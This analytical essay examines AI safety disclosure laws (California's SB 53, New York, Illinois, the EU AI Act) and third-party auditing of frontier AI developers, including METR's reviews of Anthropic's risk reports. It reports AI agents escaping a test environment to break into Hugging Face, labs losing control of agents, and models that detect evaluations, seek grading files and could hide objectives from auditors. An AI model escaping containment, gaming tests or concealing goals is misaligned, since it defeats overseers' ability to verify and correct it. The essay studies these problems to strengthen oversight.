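The law protects predictions more than statements of fact. A listed company is generally safe if it accompanies a forecast with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, although the statutory version of this protection does not cover initial public offerings. A promise to test future models is easier to defend than a claim to have tested the last one, particularly if the company adds that it may change its policy. But a warning can mislead. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of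 users' data as a possibility when it had already happened, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place in 2024. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its agents have broken into another company should not tell investors only that this could happen.

Warnings to investors can also help a company keep its promises. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report. Investors who bought shares after reading that warning would have trouble claiming they were deceived if Anthropic delayed a profitable model, so the warning makes such restraint easier, though it doesn't require it.

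The threat of liability also makes precise claims riskier for a developer than vague ones. Unless a law requires the developer to publish specifics, its lawyers have good reason to delete them, which removes the claims that outsiders could have checked.

### The cost of a bad rule

A company is sometimes right to drop a rule it set for itself. Anthropic once promised a safety margin that it later found it couldn't reliably measure. If a court could have enforced that promise, the company might have spent months on uninformative tests.

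Whether a company should lock in a rule depends on which has the higher expected cost, keeping a bad rule or dropping a good one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rule turns out to be bad, and keeping it would then cost $100 million. There is also a 20% chance that the rule is good but the company will want to drop it anyway, which would cost the public $1 billion. Leaving the company free to change the rule has an expected cost of $200 million (20% of $1 billion), while locking it has an expected cost of $30 million (30% of $100 million), so locking it is better. But if keeping a bad rule also cost $1 billion, the expected cost of locking it would be $300 million, and the company should stay free to change it.

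A third option is to let someone else approve changes. With the original figures, if this gatekeeper decides correctly 90% of the time, the expected cost is $23 million, slightly less than with a locked rule. If they are right only half the time, it rises to $115 million. An outside gatekeeper is worth having only if they are competent and have no stake in the decision.

OpenAI can change or end its agreement with California at any time if the state's attorney general consents. One observer said in Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a public offering at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes. The attorney general also has some stake in keeping OpenAI in California. The agreement's preamble mentions the thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to the state, and its first numbered term is that OpenAI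 will keep its headquarters there.

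## What do disclosure laws let outsiders check?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies still write their own frameworks, but they can be fined for departing from them or misdescribing them. The state's attorney general can also demand answers from an unwilling company. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws with similar aims. All of these laws make it easier to catch a company contradicting itself, but they differ widely in whether anyone can check that what it publishes is true.

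### Whom California's law covers

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the veto led to an expert working group, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it summed up as "trust but verify".

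The text of the law, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything could therefore train the world's most capable model without having to publish a framework.

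Nearly everything in the law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The threat must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also leaves out harm spread over many incidents, such as a chatbot giving thousands of people bad medical advice one at a time.

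### What developers must disclose

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a developer can limit its obligations under the framework by promising little.

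The company must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it needs nobody's permission to make the change. It can also choose which document the law holds it to. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

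A developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model by the day of release. A large developer's report must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it never releases, such as the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. For internal models, the company sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

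| What is disclosed | To whom | Who verifies it | Maximum penalty for a large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, with reasons for any change | The public | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can investigate | $1 million per violation |
| Transparency report on each released model | The public | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can investigate | $1 million per violation |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | The law assigns nobody to check them | $1 million per violation |
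| Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | The office must review each report | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law excuses a statement only if it was reasonable and made in good faith, so a sincere but careless claim can still be a violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty but, unlike investors suing under securities law, does not have to show that anyone lost money because of the statement.

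The penalty is small. In the earlier example of a developer that could gain $40 million by skipping two weeks of testing, a single $1 million fine would leave it $39 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. The state would have to prove more than 40 separate violations to remove the incentive. The maximum fine was $10 million until late amendments reduced it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53 sets no fine for them. Bad publicity probably deters a company more than these fines do, if somebody notices the breach.

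### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged a possible violation within six weeks of California's AI safety law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

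OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with High cyber capability could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

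The Midas Project made its case without a leak, by comparing what the framework required with what the system card described. But it couldn't establish whether the model lacked the autonomy in question. OpenAI had no definitive test for this either, and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project could only point out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks unaided.

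OpenAI's position is weakest on timing. If it thought the rule was unclear, it could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons, as the law allows. Instead, it explained the rule in the document that announced the model, which makes it look as if the company fitted the rule to the model. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

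### Which incidents count

Companies rarely volunteer their failures, which is why Avin and colleagues had suggested a legal duty to report them. A developer can choose what to put in its system card, but it cannot choose when something goes wrong. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

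- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, and there is no sign that they caused close to a billion dollars in damage. The remaining criterion is deception, and it is debatable whether agents deceive anyone by escaping through a hole in their test environment. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office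 of state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any incident in the past year met it. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose this kind of loss of control. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending that law.

A lower threshold would not help with incidents that the developer misses. The 15 days to report an incident begin when the developer discovers it, and OpenAI says it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. A company that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting anyone report an incident, including the victim, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review reports from developers.

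The public will not see the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish only anonymous totals, once a year from 2027. If the first total is six incidents, a customer will not be able to tell how many, if any, involved her supplier.

### When the attorney general asks

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate OpenAI without an incident report. In late September 2026 his office subpoenaed the company for details of its models' security and the risks they pose, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers.

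California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring, while it was failing to follow its internal policies. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

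The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still be relevant. But the older laws have no 50-victim threshold, so they are easier to use against a company whose agents have so far only broken into computers.

The investigation appears to have uncovered at least one fact that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to publish. According to the complaint, the company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But such investigations are slow, and the attorney general must already suspect something to begin one.

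### What employees can report

Employees often know of problems before anyone else has reason to suspect them. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 1047, they complained that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks, and doubted that special forms of corporate governance would change this.

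SB 53 protects certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They are protected even if they are wrong, as long as they have reasonable cause for their belief. If an employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

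Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. This could have mattered at OpenAI, where two employees' warnings about monitoring went to executives.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that limited who is eligible, and the legislature also removed contractors. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but that is little help to an engineer who has noticed something dangerous but legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to the press, although the public learned of the two employees' emails through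 the New York Times.

A rough calculation shows why the number of protected people matters. Suppose 20 people know that a company skipped its tests, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

If legal protection doubled each person's chance to 6%, this would rise from 46% to 71%. If it did so for only five of the 20, the figure would be about 54%. These numbers are invented, and colleagues who share a manager and a stake in the company don't decide independently. In the earlier example, even 46% would make cheating unprofitable if the penalty were $100 million. If the penalty were $1 million, no number of whistleblowers would make it unprofitable unless their reports also seriously damaged the company's business.

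### Disclosure without verification

A company's disclosure is verified only when someone else establishes whether it is true. Suppose a company reports in a system card that specialists spent 200 hours trying to get a model to help them make a dangerous virus, and failed. Any reader can confirm that the card appeared on time. Readers can also compare it with the framework, as the Midas Project did, to see whether the company ran the kind of test it had promised.

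To check the result of a biological-risk test, an outsider would need much more than the company's summary. Developers often run such tests on a version of the model that has been trained not to refuse, which they don't sell. She would also need biologists and somewhere safe to keep the answers. Even then, she could not tell whether the company had run five other tests and left them out of its summary. If the company used a model only internally, she would have nothing to test.

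General wording makes disclosures harder to check. "We monitor our models during testing" could mean that engineers read the logs every day or that another AI model skims them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions congressional testimony by METR that many frontier companies mainly use the second method.

Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, unless the description would reveal the protected information. The rule is sensible, but the unredacted version is useful only to someone who can demand to see it.

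Before the law took effect, the advocacy group ARI published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which notes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This fairly describes the first year, when most leads came from a watchdog, a newspaper and a hacked company.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

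New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian model, with the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Its deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours, much shorter than California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so New York should have staff assigned to read the documents. Like SB 53, it does not require an outside audit.

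Illinois's SB 315 requires frameworks and transparency reports, much as California's SB 53 does, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law sets rules on what the auditors can see, how long companies must keep the results and what they must publish, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, two years later than Illinois, to give a small industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. Amendments then removed the audit requirement, according to the California Legislature's summary.

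The EU's AI Act relies more on a regulator. It has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and it presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, which include a single death or serious harm to property. The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

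Much of this information goes to the European Commission's AI Office and not to the public, so a European customer may be able to read less than a Californian one. But the Commission can check the information it receives. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers. A company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion. A fine of that size would deter the developer that stands to gain $40 million if the chance of detection were above about 3%.

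The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that it did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. EU whistleblower rules protect contractors as well as employees, but they may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco.

### What California still has to settle

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, is the most detailed guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as meant to ease a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act before they understand AI, but may leave people to come to harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence that later laws will need. The paper notes that in the year after SB 53 passed, risks that had been hypothetical became documented, as models exploited unknown software flaws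 and got into other organisations' databases.

By that standard the first year was disappointing, because the most important piece of evidence, the Hugging Face incident, apparently fell below the law's reporting threshold. Singer and colleagues say that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to build up organisations that can evaluate models. It also has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports officials should handle first. They also want the state to prepare for AI that does AI research entirely by itself.

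The hardest of these questions is how much detail a framework should include. A detailed framework gives outsiders more to check, but it also gives the company more ways to break the law, and the details may be out of date within months. If the state requires detail and then fines companies for small departures from it, companies will learn to write less. The state could avoid this by being lenient about slips that companies report promptly, such as Anthropic's tests that finished three days late, and reserving penalties for concealment.

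Singer and colleagues describe the law more generously than ARI does, writing that it empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. ARI's account is closer to the text, which lets officials review incident reports and sue a company but gives nobody a routine right to inspect a model or the records behind a system card. The report's list of contributors also shows how few people have the relevant expertise. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't make their advice wrong, but California will often have to choose between advisers who know the companies well and advisers who are independent of them.

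### Secrecy, box-ticking and cost

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, since criminals could learn from detailed test results and thieves from a description of a company's defences. The redaction rule and confidential reporting to a government office address much of this concern, but outsiders then have to trust the officials who read the full version. That is still better than trusting the company alone, because the officials do not profit from the model's release. However, it only works if they have the time and skill to understand what they read.

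Critics of disclosure also expect companies to produce all the required documents and change nothing. SB 53 makes this possible by letting companies set their own standards. ARI quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Defenders of disclosure can reply that empty documents are informative when competitors publish fuller ones, and that companies have to be careful what they claim once false claims are illegal. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This reply is convincing as a case for a starting point, but it would be more convincing if someone checked at least a sample of the documents, as accountants do with company accounts.

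Writing the documents is a modest cost for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which were publishing system cards before any law required them. Complying with different rules in every state is a more serious burden. A developer that discovers an incident may have 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California, and the states' definitions may diverge as legislators amend them. SB 53 reduces this burden slightly by overriding local rules within California and allowing the state to accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own.

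No such federal law exists yet. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would set up a national framework and suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Outsiders could then check more or less than they can now, depending on whether the national rules included anything like Illinois's audits or the Commission's power to test a model itself.

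## What can an outside auditor establish?

In an audit, an independent party with access to non-public information examines a developer's claims and practices. This includes checking inside the company whether its published documents are true, which California's disclosure law does not provide for. What an audit can establish depends mostly on how much of the non-public information the auditor gets to see.

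### Testing a model and auditing a company

Most outside checks on AI have been model tests, in which a developer lets an outside group examine what one model can do, often shortly before release. METR has published such tests since March 2023, when it examined GPT-4 and an early Claude model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists these tests separately from its newer assessments of whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot company assessment in early 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the risks it found from misaligned agents working inside those companies.

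A company audit also covers security, staff use of unreleased models, and how managers decide that a model is safe enough. Even an excellent test of OpenAI's next product would have missed the cause of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes mainly to an unreleased prototype. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that risk depends on both the model and the procedures around it, such as whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning. Nobody could have learned from questioning the model that OpenAI's staff had advised continuing the test after an alert.

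*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for auditing a whole company. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Several of the new paper's 48 authors work for groups that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in concluding that more auditing is needed. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by third parties who verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The definition includes standards because a company that promises little can keep all its promises. Evaluating a company this way requires standards to exist, but Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that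 nobody had yet settled what a rigorous AI audit involves.

The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as using a model for cyberattacks
- behaviour that nobody intended, from faulty code to an agent that pursues the wrong goal
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- what the paper calls emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or chatbots that make self-harm easier

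This is much broader than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

Brundage and colleagues worry most about audits that are accurate about what they examined but misleading about the company as a whole. An auditor may study a well-behaved flagship product while the company runs a riskier research model internally. The company may loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when other software splits the request into steps that look harmless, and a company with a well-defended public product may store its model weights carelessly. To avoid such mistakes, the lead auditor has to look at the models, how the company makes decisions, and its computing hardware. If nobody can explain what a thousand chips are being used for, the company may be training a model that the auditor has never heard of.

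### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors take more on trust in some audits than in others, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell how much. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The feasibility estimates in the table date from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that heavy investment starts soon.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor still assumes | Feasible? |
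|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, including versions with the filters off; written statements from the company; interviews with a few key staff | The company's statements are true | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with several systems and a partial view of their internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and of decisions; interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Expected by mid-2026 |
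| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The monitoring works as intended, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several separately chosen teams; tamper-evident records; checks on the chips themselves; unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Not yet; perhaps late 2027 |

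Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, but they warn that these figures are very uncertain. For a company that could lose $40 million from a two-week release delay, as in the earlier example, the fee would matter much less than the delay.

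Material deception by the company is hard to rule out because the company produces most of what an auditor sees, and only AAL-4 aims to do it. Suppose a developer gives the auditor a list of 40 models, and its staff skipped the safety tests on two of them. An auditor who picks ten models at random has a 44% chance of picking at least one of the two, and would need to examine 31 to be 95% sure of doing so. Random sampling is a good way to catch sloppiness, but if the developer knows about the skipped tests and leaves those two models off the list, the auditor can examine all the other 38 and find nothing wrong.

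An AAL-3 auditor has a way to detect the omission. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a model missing from the list should show up as computing the company can't account for. Brundage and colleagues expect this level to expose most concealment. It still fails if the company has tampered with the monitoring, and they concede that anyone who thinks the company would exploit any opening should not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. At AAL-4 the auditor no longer depends on records the company could have altered. The evidence comes from the chips, through attested evaluations and similar techniques, from surprise visits, and from employees, who are offered cash rewards for reporting hidden computing. This approach is based on the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side assumes the other would cheat if it could.

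### One claim at each level

A developer might claim, "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before our employees use it." The claim is realistic, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the review before internal deployment.

At AAL-1 the auditor would read the company's testing policy, ask a few senior people whether staff follow it, and get a signed statement that they do. She could also run her own tests on the one model under audit and compare her results with the company's. If they are similar, she has learned that the company tested this model competently, or at least that its results are about right, but she has learned very little about whether it tests every model.

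At AAL-2, the auditor would choose a sample of models and compare the date each model's tests finished with the date an employee outside the test team first used it. She would take both dates from the logs, not from a prepared summary. She would also rerun some of the tests, read the records of the meetings that approved internal use, and ask engineers in other departments when they first got access. An engineer's memory of trying a model a week before its tests finished is stronger evidence than policy documents. If everything matches, she can say that the company followed its rule in the cases she examined.

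An AAL-3 auditor would watch the rule in operation, with access to every model and an automatic alert whenever somebody starts using one that has no completed test on file. She would also compare the computing records with the list of models. But the paper's sample conclusion for this level covers only training runs above an agreed size, and further training that removes a model's refusals takes far less computing than creating the model did. A developer could therefore pass honestly while an untested, modified copy was in use internally.

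If the company were determined to deceive her, the auditor could establish the claim only at AAL-4. At that level, the chips would record which model ran and when, in a form the company could not alter without being detected. The auditors would also try to defeat their own checks to find out whether the company could.

Even then, the claim would not establish that the tests were good enough to find a dangerous capability, so somebody has to judge that at every level. OpenAI could also have followed this rule perfectly without preventing the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents responsible escaped during a test of dangerous capabilities.

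### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. The first review was a pilot in October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed in March. The reviewers had an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and thought it presented most of its evidence clearly.

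The most instructive case is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from the spring of 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research, because Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It had announced this judgment in February, two weeks before it removed that threshold from its policy. Models did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the results were no longer very informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

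METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster research. It already had answers to more than two dozen questions from its previous review. METR found the survey weak. When employees rated how likely the model was to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest option was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so sixteen such answers would be consistent with a risk of 1% or of 49%. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and one table of questions was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

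Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. After Anthropic wrote to them individually, four gave the lowest answer and one never directly answered the question. Anthropic's report nevertheless stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of the review, METR (2026) classed this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anyone could read about the five employees in the system card, but METR learned of the missing answer only because it could ask.

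METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's report did not show this. The reviewers relied instead on their own tests of the model, and on its having been on public sale for months without any credible report of it automating a science. They would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if they had only had Anthropic's evidence. This should worry anyone who hopes to audit unreleased models, which have no record of public use.

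The reviewers stated the limits of their review. They saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees, and they did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. They lacked the expertise to say whether progress in automating AI research gives early warning of similar progress in biology or cybersecurity. They also did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep so much of the evidence private. The review is roughly AAL-1 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues, although METR examined Anthropic's reasoning more closely than that level requires.

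METR then reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report, with far more access for one than for the other. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR's reviewers also had extensive internal data. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

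*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate that AI developers sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public report that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2", but conceded in the private version that it might well be more. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was defensible but left readers with a different impression from the one Anthropic's staff had, and a reviewer who had seen only the public report could not have noticed the difference.

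METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider can read METR's conclusions but see little of the evidence behind them, so she has to rely on METR's judgment where she previously had to rely on Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is competent and free to disagree, which depends partly on how it is paid, how it is selected and what it is allowed to publish.

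Outside auditors' access has deepened quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but considers them well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. Both companies' arrangements have features of AAL-2 and, in Anthropic's case, perhaps a little of AAL-3, though neither company has given anyone the authority to examine whatever they like. More documents won't be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, said that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors most need access to people.

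### A model that behaves well when tested

An honest company can still be wrong about its own model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of behavioural testing can show that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but does not reveal. A model with such a goal could recognise when it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Its test record would be the same as that of a model without one, so an auditor could not use the record to tell them apart.

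Bayes' rule gives the same result, because a model that conceals perfectly passes as often as an innocent one, so a pass doesn't help the auditor tell them apart. An auditor can, however, confirm that a model has a dangerous capability by seeing it used once, for example to build a working cyberattack.

The argument is correct about perfect concealers, but real models may be clumsy ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an auditor puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10%, and thinks that 60% of models with one would conceal it perfectly while the tests would catch the rest. If the model passes, she should lower her estimate to

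0.10 × 0.60 ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. The tests were worth running. But a hundred more of the same kind would leave her at 6%, because the only suspects left are those that the tests can't catch. As models get better at concealment, the share of perfect concealers rises and a pass is worth less.

There is some evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that signs of this recognition rose from 1–2% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% with experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the files that would grade them. When researchers suppressed the awareness, covert misbehaviour increased, which suggests that ordinary tests had understated it. In August 2026 the research group Transluce found that models also adapt to whoever they think is asking.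 Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI laboratories. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their written reasoning, which gave auditors a clue, but newer ones no longer do.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. They think behavioural tests are good enough for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability, but that claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive are fragile if they rest on such tests. Their title overstates what the laws demand. A developer can comply with SB 53 by describing its approach to risk and then following it, without proving anything about its models' objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that complying with a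 law is different from verifying a claim, and their point holds for any company, regulator or customer who treats a clean test report as proof of good intentions.

### Looking inside the model

If the outputs are the same, the difference must be in the computation that produces them. An auditor with white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and internal activity, can look for it there. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the model's internal activity while it gives answers they know to be honest or deceptive, and fit a simple formula that separates the two groups. They then apply the formula to new answers.

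Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. How useful this is depends on how common deception is. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, then among 100,000 answers the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. An auditor with time to investigate could tolerate that, since she wants to know whether the model deceives at all, but a company could not block every flagged answer.

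In a blind exercise, one group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. Teams with tools for studying the model's internals did much better than a team that had no access to the data. This suggests that deep access helps auditors, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the data. In another experiment, researchers used probes to track a model's inclination to refuse a request. That inclination sometimes dropped sharply partway through the model's reasoning, before anything appeared in the output.

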